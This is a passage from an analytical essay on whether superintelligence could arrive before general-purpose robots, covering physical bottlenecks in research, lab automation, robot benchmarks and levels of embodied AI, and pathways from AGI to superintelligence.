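A weaker bridge claim is that superintelligence could arrive without general-purpose robots, but only slowly. An AI might think a thousand times faster than a chemist and still have to wait just as long for a reaction to finish. Physical processes also limit how fast chips can be made and new data collected. On this view, robots matter because they could speed up the physical work. How much they matter depends on how much of research is physical and how much of that work robots could do faster.

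### Why experiments take time

Genewein and colleagues introduced the embodied bottleneck together with the abstraction barrier, but experiments would slow AI down even without the barrier. A drug designed entirely with familiar concepts may still be poisonous, and nobody can rule that out by reasoning alone.

Some of the delay comes from the fixed time that natural processes take, such as chemical reactions and cell growth. Researchers can sometimes shorten these tests, for example by putting paint under strong lamps for a month to imitate ten years of sunlight, but then they have to assume that the lamps do the same damage.

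Changing or adding laboratory equipment also takes time. A computer can switch programs in an instant and copy them a million times, but a microscope cannot turn into a centrifuge, and a laboratory that wants a hundred more centrifuges has to wait for people to build, deliver and install them. Genewein and colleagues call this limitation "physical non-universality".

Simulation would avoid both kinds of delay, but some systems are too complex for any computer to predict precisely enough over long periods. Genewein and colleagues give new organisms and the weather as examples. Researchers would have to grow a new microbe for a year to learn what it does over that time.

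General-purpose robots would mainly help by moving things, such as installing centrifuges and carrying samples between them all night. They could not make cells grow faster. For complex systems that we lack simulations for, they would help only by running more real experiments.

Genewein and colleagues warn that the need for physical experiments could introduce "a physical, linear slowdown" into recursive self-improvement, so that machine intelligence would grow at the pace of laboratory science rather than computing. They leave open how large the effect would be.

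### The speed-up formula

A simple formula gives a first estimate. Let *f* be the share of research time that goes into physical work, and suppose that AI makes everything else *k* times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. They use it to work out how much faster a program will run if only part of it can use extra processors.

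A ten-year research project might involve two years of physical work and eight years of reading, planning, calculating and writing, so *f* is 0.2. If AI does the mental work 100 times as fast, that part takes about a month. The physical work still takes two years, which is now 96 percent of the total time, so the whole project goes only about 4.8 times as fast.

| Physical share of research time | Physical work | Everything else | Whole project |
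|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Same speed | 100 times as fast | 4.8 times as fast |
| 20% | Same speed | 200 times as fast | 4.9 times as fast |
| 20% | Twice as fast | 100 times as fast | 9.3 times as fast |
| 5% | Same speed | 100 times as fast | 16.8 times as fast |
| 40% | Same speed | 100 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast |
| 40% | Twice as fast | 100 times as fast | 4.9 times as fast |

Once AI does the mental work 100 times as fast as people, doubling that speed hardly speeds up the project. But if better robots halved the time the physical work takes, the project would go from 4.8 to 9.3 times its original speed.

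Whether robots could make the project go 9.3 times as fast depends on how much of the physical time is waiting. Suppose that one of the two physical years is spent waiting for cells to grow and the other handling samples and equipment. Robots would then have to do all the handling instantly to reach 9.3. If they did it ten times as fast as people, the project would go about 8.5 times as fast. Imperfect robots could therefore provide most of the benefit, but no robot could take the project beyond 9.3 unless the waiting also became shorter.

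The formula also reveals a problem with the definition of superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues expect such a system to finish its work perhaps ten or more times faster than a large group of experts. If only the mental work is sped up, by a factor of 100, the system can be ten times faster overall only if physical work takes no more than about 9 percent of the experts' time. Read strictly, the definition could exclude an enormously intelligent machine because its cell cultures grow no faster than the experts' do. To qualify in such a field, the machine would have to get by with fewer experiments or find a way to run them faster.

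Anthropic's *Introducing our Science Blog* (2026) discusses the idea of a "compressed 21st century", in which decades of scientific progress happen within a few years. Fitting fifty years of progress into five would require research to go ten times as fast. In a field where physical work takes 40 percent of the time, that work would have to become a little more than four times as fast, even if everything else became 100 times as fast.

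### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats research as a fixed list of tasks that people or machines do one after another, but laboratories can run many experiments at once. Running 36,000 experiments in sequence, at one an hour day and night, would take about four years, but an automated laboratory can put hundreds of small reactions on a single plate. The pace then depends on how many rounds of experiments must wait for the results of the previous round. A study of whether a drug slows ageing in mice, for example, takes about as long with a thousand mice as with ten.

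An AI that chooses experiments better needs fewer of them to reach the same result. Halving the physical work saves as much time as using robots that work twice as fast. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a small test of this. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two candidates from his own reading and experience, and Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's AI agent, chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring.

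The same agent took two days to suggest how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. Its top-ranked explanation was the one that José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out and had not yet published. Knowing the answer at the start would have saved them years spent on wrong ideas, but they would still have had to confirm it in the laboratory. Google DeepMind selected both cases to show what its product can do, and five drugs are too few to measure how often AI chooses better than an expert.

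Simulation can turn physical work into digital work, which lowers *f*. If good simulations cut the physical share from 20 percent to 5 percent, the overall speed-up rises from 4.8 to 16.8, well above the speed-up from robots that double the speed of physical work. But simulation works best for systems that people already understand well, and new discoveries often concern poorly understood ones.

Other omissions make the formula too optimistic. Research tends to get harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Bloom and other economists that keeping chips improving at their usual rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. A company could start 18 times as many artificial researchers within hours or weeks, but they would do only the mental work. If later discoveries also take more experiments, *f* will grow over time.

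Some delays are institutional rather than mental or physical. Google DeepMind describes refuting ideas as both "physical and institutional". A drug company, for example, has to recruit patients for a trial and wait for a regulator to approve it. A robot could take blood samples, but it wouldn't make the regulator decide sooner.

### What working scientists report

If AI has already sped up the mental side of research, untested ideas should be piling up. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Forty-one percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk.

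Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 percent of the scientists in the survey said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

The formula predicts this pattern, but the survey cannot show how large the effect is. A backlog can grow even while a laboratory tests more ideas than before, if AI supplies new ones faster than the laboratory can test them. Many of the extra hypotheses may not be worth testing. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

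Checking AI output also slows these scientists down. Codreanu told Hall that among those who save time with AI, 89 percent spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. Some of this checking is desk work that better AI could speed up. Checking is harder in some fields than in others. A computer can check a proof against formal rules, but to check a prediction about what a protein does, somebody has to make the protein and test it in a living system.

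Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions with the company's AI, Claude, and modelled how much more science the same budget could produce if AI took over every non-physical task. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), the estimate was 15 to 16 times as much in fields such as computing, mathematics and statistics, but only three to four times as much in biology, chemistry and materials science. Researchers in those three fields spend about 40 percent of their time on physical work.

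The simple formula gives an even lower limit for that share. If scientists who now spend 40 percent of their time on physical work could spend all their time on it, they would do 2.5 times as many experiments. Anthropic's economic model also makes assumptions about costs and how tasks combine, so its figures may differ from the formula's. Both methods put biology and chemistry far behind computing.

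With AI's current abilities, Anthropic's model gives much smaller gains: 2.02 times the output in statistics, 1.96 in computing and 1.41 in chemistry. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, stresses that these are scenarios based on assumptions, not forecasts. It also says that scientists hardly used Claude for the fifth of research tasks that AI is least able to do, which includes most physical work.

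AI also does not yet speed up all the mental work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. The value of *k* is therefore still far below 100 for most scientists. When *k* is low, physical work limits progress less. With *f* at 0.2 and *k* at 2, a project goes about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the speed of the physical work too raises that only to 2 times. Better laboratory robots will speed up research more once AI can do most of the other work.

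### Protein designs and the laboratories that test them

Protein design shows how far an AI can get before it needs a laboratory. Many drugs are proteins that work by binding to a target, such as a molecule on the surface of a cancer cell. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that the models designed new proteins using reasoning and code. The designs still had to be tested in a laboratory to find out whether they worked, and the tests found evidence of binding across five targets.

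Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude performed as well as or better than leading human experts at designing proteins that bind to chosen targets. Claude spent 24 to 48 hours on each campaign, made every design decision without human input, and delivered 30 designs for each of 16 targets. Two outside laboratories then made all the proteins exactly as designed and measured how well they bound. The measurements were clear for 15 targets, and Claude had designed a binding protein for 14 of them.

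Claude had no robot body and didn't need one to get the protein designs tested, because laboratories already made and tested proteins for paying customers. But showing that a protein binds to its target is only an early step towards a medicine. The best designs still have to be tested on animals and then on patients, which takes years. Robots could help run these tests, but researchers would still have to wait to see how the disease progressed.

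An AI can also control laboratory equipment. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The companies wanted to make protein more cheaply in a test tube, using molecular machinery taken from cells. This method suits fast automation unusually well because it avoids the wait for living cells to grow.

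Buntz (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 autonomously ran 36,000 protein synthesis experiments* that GPT-5 analysed data, formed hypotheses and designed the protein synthesis experiments, while Ginkgo's automation carts did the physical work. After more than 36,000 experiments, the cost of producing the protein had fallen by 40 percent.

The word "autonomously" in that headline somewhat overstates the AI's independence. People still had to handle the reagents and improve the procedures, as The Decoder points out. All the cost results came from one protein and one production system. When the team tried 12 other proteins, a common detection method found only six of them. One whole plate made no protein because a unit conversion error meant it contained only two sugars. In a later article, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, Buntz also warns against giving the AI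 all the credit.

AI can also reduce physical work by improving experimental procedures. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, had GPT-5 refine a standard method of molecular cloning, which scientists use to insert and copy pieces of DNA. Over several rounds of experiments, the model found a new mechanism that made the method 79 times as efficient. A laboratory that gets more copies from each attempt can make fewer attempts, which saves time whether a person or a machine does the pipetting.

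These projects weaken the argument that AI needs general-purpose robots to do experimental science. Specialised machines handled many repetitive experiments, and human technicians did the tasks the machines could not do. This works because a well-planned laboratory can reduce many experiments to the same few movements, such as adding a liquid, warming a plate and taking a reading.

Laboratory automation works less well when the movements keep changing. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built fully virtual AI laboratories, told Hall that automated laboratories are still limited mostly to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder. Automated laboratories can also be extremely expensive. Google DeepMind, which is investing in one, agrees that they suit only some fields and are still at an early stage. A general-purpose robot, like a human technician,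 could use a laboratory built for people, clean a cage, collect soil from a riverbank and replace a broken pump.

The argument for general robots in science is therefore mostly about the number of workers. In the example with *f* at 0.2, AI frees the staff from four-fifths of their work, so the same people can do five times as many experiments. If AI proposes fifty times as many good experiments, the laboratory needs ten times as many workers. Training that many technicians would take years, while a factory that already makes robots could make more. But the extra robots would be valuable only if the experiments were worth doing and specialised machines couldn't do them more cheaply. In 2026 governments are mainly paying for specialised machines. The US National Science Foundation, for example, has committed $100 million to a national network of automated laboratories.

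### AI research, chips and construction

The speed of laboratory biology may matter little if superintelligence comes from AI research, which is mostly digital. A researcher changes a training method, trains a model and measures the result, all on computers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

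AI researchers still have to wait for their computers. A large training run can last weeks, and a cleverer researcher cannot make the chips run faster. The formula still applies, but *f* now stands mainly for computing time, which a robot would not shorten. More chips would help, as would algorithms that need less computation to learn.

Genewein and colleagues give figures that separate these two kinds of progress. They estimate that effective compute, the amount of computing available after allowing for better software, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, a dollar buys 1.5 times as much hardware, companies spend 2.5 times as much, and algorithms become three times as efficient. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10.

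If physical limits stopped hardware growth for three years while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow 27-fold instead of about a thousandfold. That would be a severe slowdown, but still a great deal of progress from software alone. The figure might be lower, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments on more chips, or higher if AI made the research more productive.

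The embodied bottleneck would limit self-improving AI most directly in chip making, which is why Genewein and colleagues single out hardware. AI can speed up chip design. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, has already helped design Google's next generation of AI chips. But manufacturing the chips then takes months, and building a new factory takes years.

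Humanoid robots would add little on the production line, where specialised machines already work more precisely than any hand could. They might be more useful in building new factories, data centres and power stations. This requires people to pour concrete, pull cables and fit pipes in conditions that vary from site to site, which specialised machines handle badly. Robots that can do this work might bring the next advance in AI forward by years if it requires a hundred times as many chips, but they would make almost no difference if it requires only a better algorithm.

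## What general embodiment would be and how close robots are

A humanoid that could pull cables on one building site would not speed up construction much if engineers had to retrain it for the next one. By definition, a robot with general embodiment would not need such retraining. To test for this directly, testers could pick a hundred tasks at random from all the physical tasks people do at home and at work, take the robot to unfamiliar places and tell it what to do. They would then count the tasks it finished to an ordinary person's standard in a reasonable time. The published tests are all much narrower, but they show which parts of the problem robots can already handle.

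### Five levels of embodied AGI

The scale in *Toward Embodied AGI*, which Wang and Sun published in May 2025, grades robots on four dimensions.

| Level | What the robot can do | Senses | Humanlike cognition | Real-time response | Generalises to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | One well-defined task | Partial | No | No | Unseen environments |
| L2 | Tasks that combine several known skills | Partial | No | No | Similar tasks |
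| L3 | Many kinds of task, but not reliably when they are new | Full | No | Partial | Limited types of task |
| L4 | A broad range of tasks it has never seen | Full | Partial | Yes | Open-ended tasks |
| L5 | Nearly everything people need in daily life | Full | Yes | Yes | Open-ended tasks |

A robot with full senses must hear as well as see, though touch is optional at L3. Humanlike cognition includes self-awareness, an understanding of social relationships, and a memory that keeps adding skills and revising what it holds. A robot responds in real time if it can adjust to a change while moving. Most robots that Wang and Sun reviewed took in a whole instruction before acting.

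Three familiar machines show where the scale works and where it doesn't.

| | Factory arm | Driverless taxi | Household robot trained on a few chores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Humanlike cognition | None | Very little | Very little |
| Real-time response | Very little | Yes | Partial |
| Generalises to | Nothing beyond its workstation | New traffic situations | New homes |
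| Level | L1 at most | L1 or L2 | L1 or L2 |

The factory arm fits the written description of L1, but it repeats a fixed routine and so cannot cope with unseen environments, which the table requires even at L1.

The taxi reacts to traffic as quickly as an L4 robot must, but it can only drive. Wang and Sun's comparison with autonomous driving can mislead because driving levels measure how much of one job a car can do without help, while the embodied levels mostly measure how many kinds of job a robot can do. A taxi that never needed a human driver would be at the top of the driving scale but near the bottom of the embodied scale.

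The household robot's level depends on what counts as a different kind of task. Wang and Sun give grasping and dancing as an example of two kinds, and most household chores differ less than those do. They also set no success rate for "reliably", so a robot that makes the bed properly half the time has no clear level. They call humanlike cognition essential at every level, but their table requires none below L4. The table adds safety to the requirements for the body only at L5, although a much simpler robot could hurt a toddler.

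General embodiment is closest to L4 but does not require L4's social abilities. A deaf robot that could mend roofs, cook and change beds in any town would have general embodiment but rank only at L2, because L3 requires hearing. Generalisation and speed matter most for the bridge claim because they determine how much physical work robots could take over.

### How robot models produce movements

Many current robots run on a vision-language-action model. The model takes camera images, an instruction such as "put the mug in the sink", and usually the current positions of the robot's joints. It converts these into embeddings and produces a short sequence of movements, such as how far each joint should turn over the next fraction of a second. The motors carry out the movements, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats until the mug is in the sink.

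Some models produce movements piece by piece, as a language model produces words. Others start from random numbers and refine them over several steps into a smooth motion. Developers train both kinds on recordings of robots at work, often steered by a person, so the model learns which movements tend to follow which camera images.

A long chore also requires a plan. Often, a language model breaks the instruction into steps and a separate model carries out each one. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a planning model that decides when to switch tasks, checks whether a step worked and suggests corrections. In tests of identifying the right moment to act, such as when to stop pouring coffee, the model was 91.3 percent accurate, with an average timing error of just under a second. That is good enough for putting away a plate, but pouring coffee for an extra second can make a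 cup overflow.

Newer designs add a world model, a learned model that predicts how the environment will change, including in response to the robot's actions. *Riemann-1.0* (2026) predicts both images and movements in one system, with each compressed image covering 16 small movement steps. *CheckVLA* (2026) uses its world model to check actions while the robot carries them out. Before trying to put a spoon in a drawer, a robot with such a model can notice that the drawer has not opened.

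General language models can now also control robots by processing camera images and writing code or choosing movements. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. Using images, Astra succeeded 90 percent of the time on the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30 percent for conventional control software. When it had to pick ready-made movements from text descriptions, it succeeded only 25 percent of the time on the easier test. The image-based attempts cost about $5 each, and Toropov had to adjust the set-up for Astra's slow responses.

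Large models encode more knowledge about the world but take longer to respond. Wang and Sun's examples of real-time models have fewer than five billion parameters, a small fraction of PaLM-E's size.

### What robots could do in late 2026

The highest success rate comes from Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), Apollo 2 humanoids controlled by Gemini Robotics 2.5 picked loose metal brackets out of bins and packed them into containers with 96 percent success. Google DeepMind released the model on 10 November 2026, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model.

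The trial was a proof of concept. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that Google did not disclose the number of trials, their length or the speed of the line, so outsiders can't tell whether the robots kept up with human workers. The robots also did only one task, packing brackets, with the same bins and containers every time. The same model attempted more than 200 tasks in the laboratory, including tying a bow on a gift box and serving food with tongs. Its success rates were 30 to 100 percent higher than its predecessor's, but that doesn't show how often it succeeded.

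Homes are a harder test because the furniture and mess differ in each one. In September 2026, the robot maker Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that its humanoids had never entered. The robots, running a model called Helix 2.5, had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that they succeeded in 56 percent of trials. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (2026) gives the count as 237 out of 420 in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家*.

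Figure gave no credit for partial success in these trials. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, another Chinese report, explains that a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys for the tidying to count, and that a trial failed if a person had to step in even once for safety. But the robots had trained on all three chores in other places, so only the homes and the objects were new. Figure has shown that a trained chore can carry over to an unfamiliar home, which is one part of general embodiment. A robot that had learned to make beds would still need new training before it could clean an oven.

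The difference in skill between Helix and the robot at Mercedes-Benz may be small, even though their success rates were 56 and 96 percent. If Helix succeeded at tidying as often as it did on average across the three chores, it put away 14 toys in a row 56 percent of the time. That requires a success rate of about 96 percent with each toy, because 0.96¹⁴ is about 0.56. If the Mercedes-Benz figure counts single parts, the two robots were then about equally reliable with each object.

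*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested a wider range of tasks by giving language models control of a simulated humanoid. Each model practised a task five times, kept only its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes of four tasks, which were playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a moving cart and walking the robot to a goal. Every model could do the walking task. On the other six tasks, Astra succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher in 90 episodes, and no model finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. Artificial Analysis tested more kinds of task than Figure did, but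 it used a simulator, which only approximates how real cloth and crockery behave.

Results on RoboCasa365, a benchmark of 365 household tasks in 2,500 simulated kitchens, suggest that training on the tested tasks makes a large difference. Researchers usually report results on 50 target tasks. *CheckVLA* averaged 36.1 percent without training on the 16 multi-step tasks that the benchmark reserves as unseen. *Riemann-1.0* averaged 62.6 percent after further training on the 50 target tasks. The two systems differ in other ways, so training may explain only part of the gap.

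*Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that uses GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark without training it for the tasks. However, the system can read the code that checks whether a task has succeeded and the live values from that check, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have.

Commercial robot models still rely on special training too. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service in which customers upload data from their own robots and adapt a general model to their application. The general model reduces the data and effort they need but doesn't yet eliminate the extra training.

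Playground, a company that evaluates models and runs a robot index, published the newest overview, *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). It compares each system with π0, a Physical Intelligence model that led the index in October 2024. The best system's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. The odds that GPT-6.2 Astra outscores π0 are now about 100 to 1.

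Those odds measure how often Astra does better than an old model, not how often it completes a task. The top language model completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks in a benchmark that uses real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model use, enough to pay a cleaner for a good deal of housework.

### Why physical skill has lagged

In 1988 Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer do as well as an adult on an intelligence test or at checkers, but very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving feel easy to us because evolution has had far longer to perfect them than to perfect abstract reasoning.

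The paradox still describes the robots of 2026 fairly well. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese report from 新智元, describes RoboColiseum, a simulated competition that four leading language models entered in October. They beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than one specialised model at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but held it awkwardly. Once instructed to grip the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands.

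Most people would never think to write down such an instruction. Language models had an enormous supply of text to learn from, but no similar record exists of the movements and forces involved in housework. A robot that learns from its own work collects one hour of experience per hour, and each hour requires a working machine and often a person to steer it. A thousand robots working 16 hours a day would collect about 5.8 million hours in a year.

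Touch data is even scarcer, and robot hands are still crude. Results for Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, show how much the success rate depends on what the hands have to do. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collected Google DeepMind's figures for an Apollo humanoid, which did two groups of tasks with different hands.

| Task | Success rate |
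|---|---|
| Picking things up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Picking things up from a table | 68.4% |
| Picking things up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Handling a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Using a dustpan | 32% |

The last three tasks involve contact that changes from moment to moment, often out of the camera's view. A person closing a ziplock bag feels the two edges lock together. A robot that cannot feel this has to judge from the camera image whether the bag is shut.

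*From Foundation to Application* (2026) tested two robot models on real robots in long tasks, such as opening a refrigerator wide enough to put things inside. Both did worse when the objects were new and the robots started from different positions.

Even a high success rate may be too low for everyday use. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts correctly 99 percent of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day. Chores with more steps are also more likely to fail. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99 percent of the time and errors cannot be corrected, the chore succeeds only about 82 percent of the time. To finish it 99 times in 100, the robot would need to get each step right about 99.95 percent of the time. A robot that breaks a cup cannot undo the damage, whereas a software agent can usually undo a mistake by restoring an earlier version of a file.

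Heavy humanoids can also injure people when they make mistakes, so letting them learn by trial and error in occupied homes is risky. A strong wind can still unbalance an advanced humanoid, according to Rachman and colleagues. They report that most robots in use are single-purpose industrial machines, about five million in all, and that humanoid shipments should reach about 82,000 in 2026, up from about 2,500 in 2024. More humanoids at work would provide more data, but companies will buy them in large numbers only if the robots are already useful.

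### Can more data teach dexterity?

Rodney Brooks thinks today's humanoid robots will not become dexterous however much video their makers collect. In a 2025 essay, he argued that speech and image recognition succeeded because engineers had first worked out how to capture the right data and put it into a suitable form. Nobody has done this for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and a video of a hand records nothing they detect.

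Brooks cites an experiment in which a person takes a match from a box and lights it. With numbed fingertips, the person fumbles and takes about four times as long, although their eyes and muscles work as before. Brooks also worries about safety, because large walking robots use a lot of energy to stay upright, and when one falls, that energy can hurt anyone nearby. He advises people to stay at least three metres away from these robots.

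The match experiment shows that people rely on touch for delicate work, but robots may be able to compensate with sight. For about two decades, surgeons stitched tissue with robotic instruments that gave them almost no sense of touch, so they judged the tension by eye. They had a lifetime of experience with their own hands, which a robot lacks, but their work shows that some very fine tasks are possible without touch feedback.

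Figure is betting that recordings of people can supply most of what robots lack. *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) describes the company's plan to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. According to 腾讯科技, the resulting collection, Index, grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second. That equals about 2,100 people recording around the clock, or 18 million hours a year, three times as much as the thousand robots in the earlier example.

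Figure's test in the 30 homes bears on Brooks's argument because it compared two models that had the same design and trained on the same robot data for the three chores. The one that had first trained on Index succeeded in 56 percent of trials, and the other in 9 percent. This is good evidence that human experience can transfer to robots, though it comes from the company that sells them. 爱范儿 adds that performance rose predictably with the amount of Index data, as language models improve with more text.

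However, a clumsy grip is enough to handle toys, towels and bedding, so the experiment does little to challenge Brooks's view about delicate work. Playground provides better evidence against him. On precision tasks, the leading system's odds did not measurably improve between August 2025 and August 2026, but rose 21-fold in the next three months. If this continues on real robots without better touch sensors, Brooks will have been wrong about how much touch matters.

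Yann LeCun has long argued that language models cannot give robots an understanding of the physical world, and that robots need world models trained largely on video. He points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. He also often says that a ten-year-old can clear the table and fill the dishwasher without practice.

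The dishwasher is a good example, since the language models that Artificial Analysis tested almost never managed it. Helix 2.5 also fits LeCun's view, because it learned from human behaviour, whereas Figure's previous model started from a model trained on text and images. But LeCun underestimated language models if he thought they would be of little use in robotics. They now hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every specialised robot model.

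Eric Jang, who was then leading AI work at the humanoid maker 1X, made a more optimistic argument in 2024. A program that runs entirely inside a computer can move a file reliably, but a robot may be unable to detect whether it has flipped a light switch. Jang expected software agents to face the same uncertainty as they began to deal with customers and order taxis. Their developers would then have to solve problems that roboticists already faced, such as detecting when a task is beyond a model's abilities, predicting the consequences of an action and learning from mistakes. He therefore concluded that AGI without a body and AGI in robots should arrive at roughly the same time. He thought the hardware was ready and that robots might improve as suddenly as chatbots had.

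Jang's timing looks doubtful, since Astra can do research mathematics while robots struggle with dustpans. He also says little about hands and touch, where robots are weakest. But he was right that progress in software would carry over to robots. Among 21 language models, Playground found that those with better coding scores usually controlled robots better (rank correlation 0.81). GPT-6.2 Astra controls robots even better than its coding scores predict, which Playground attributes to extra training in using robots. General intelligence seems to be helping robots towards general embodiment, though it has not been enough by itself.

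### The level robots have reached

In May 2025 Wang and Sun placed the field between L1 and L2. They thought an earlier version of Helix was approaching L2 because it could break instructions into steps. They judged that π0.5, the successor to π0, handled new places better than new kinds of task.

By December 2026 the best robots have reached L2 under favourable conditions. Helix 2.5 can finish a long chore in an unfamiliar home by combining walking, searching and handling objects with both arms. But it fails almost half the time, so it meets Wang and Sun's standard only on a generous reading of "reliably".

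Some systems also meet part of L3. GPT-6.2 Astra can play a tune, solve a chess problem and assemble a part, a more varied set of tasks than Figure's three chores. But it is much too slow for L3's real-time requirement, and the faster robots can do only tasks they were trained on. No system in these tests combines Astra's range with Helix's speed in a real home, so the field has not reached L3, and general embodiment is further away.

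How long the rest will take is much less certain. Playground calculates that if the pace since September 2026 lasts another year, the top system will finish about nine in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks, taking three minutes and costing $12 per task. At the slower pace of the past two years, it calculates, the system will finish about a quarter. Three months is a short basis for a one-year forecast, and the benchmark leaves out most of what people do with their hands. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind quoted by Rachman and colleagues, expects robots in people's daily lives in five to ten years. Three years ago, he would have said that this would probably not happen in his lifetime.

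## Could superintelligence come before general robots?

Jie Tan's forecast would put robots in people's daily lives between about 2031 and 2036. If AI keeps getting better at AI research in the meantime, it could surpass whole research fields before any robot can clean a stranger's oven. The argument for this order has four premises:

- AI research is mostly digital, so AI can do most of it without robots.
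- Developers can copy an AGI, speed it up and organise the copies in large groups.
- Enough work by such groups produces superintelligence.
- A superintelligence can then design robots, and direct people until the robots are ready.

If the first three premises are true, superintelligence does not require general robots. The fourth premise explains how a superintelligence would get physical work done. Robots could still reach general embodiment before superintelligence arrives, because the order also depends on how quickly each develops.

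### From one AGI to a million

A human expert takes decades to train, and nobody can duplicate one. By contrast, Genewein and colleagues note that developers can copy an AI together with everything it has learned, pause it, move it to a faster computer, and pass on what one copy learns to all the others.

Running copies of an AI also gets cheaper. If the cost of running a given AI task falls fourfold a year, which Genewein and colleagues consider conservative, a task that needs $1 billion of computing today will cost about $244,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. They also cite an estimate that the number of AI workers could grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a company that started with 1,000 AGIs would have 625,000 after two years.

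Such numbers easily exceed the amount of thinking in Genewein and colleagues' test for superintelligence, in which 30,000 experts work for ten years, or 300,000 years in total. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes an AI company running 300,000 copies of a model at about 50 times human speed. Those copies would do 300,000 years of thinking in about a week.

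But a week of their thinking might achieve much less than the experts would in ten years. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and some steps have to wait for the results of others. They also need computers to run experiments. In the scenario, the copies do as much thinking as 15 million people but speed up the company's algorithmic progress only about 50-fold, because they don't have enough chips to test all their ideas.

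### Four pathways from AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four possible pathways from AGI to superintelligence, and expect several to operate at once. They don't try to forecast robotics, but each pathway needs some physical work.

The first pathway is scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Past gains have followed fairly regular mathematical curves, but nobody knows whether following those curves further would lead to superintelligence. High-quality human text may also run out later this decade. Developers could replace some of it by letting a model spend longer on each problem and training the next model on its best answers. Scaling needs more physical work than the other pathways because it requires building chip factories, power stations and data centres.

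The second pathway is a new paradigm, such as a different training method or a kind of computer that works more like a brain. A better training method might run on existing chips and need almost no physical work, but a new kind of computer would need new factories. Genewein and colleagues think such breakthroughs are nearly impossible to forecast.

In the third pathway, a large group of AGIs becomes superintelligent together, even if no member is much smarter than a person. The group could work like a company, except that its chief executive could talk to every employee. It could also work like a market, in which agents buy and sell services. Adding members takes more chips or more efficient software, and the group needs laboratories for problems that concern the physical world.

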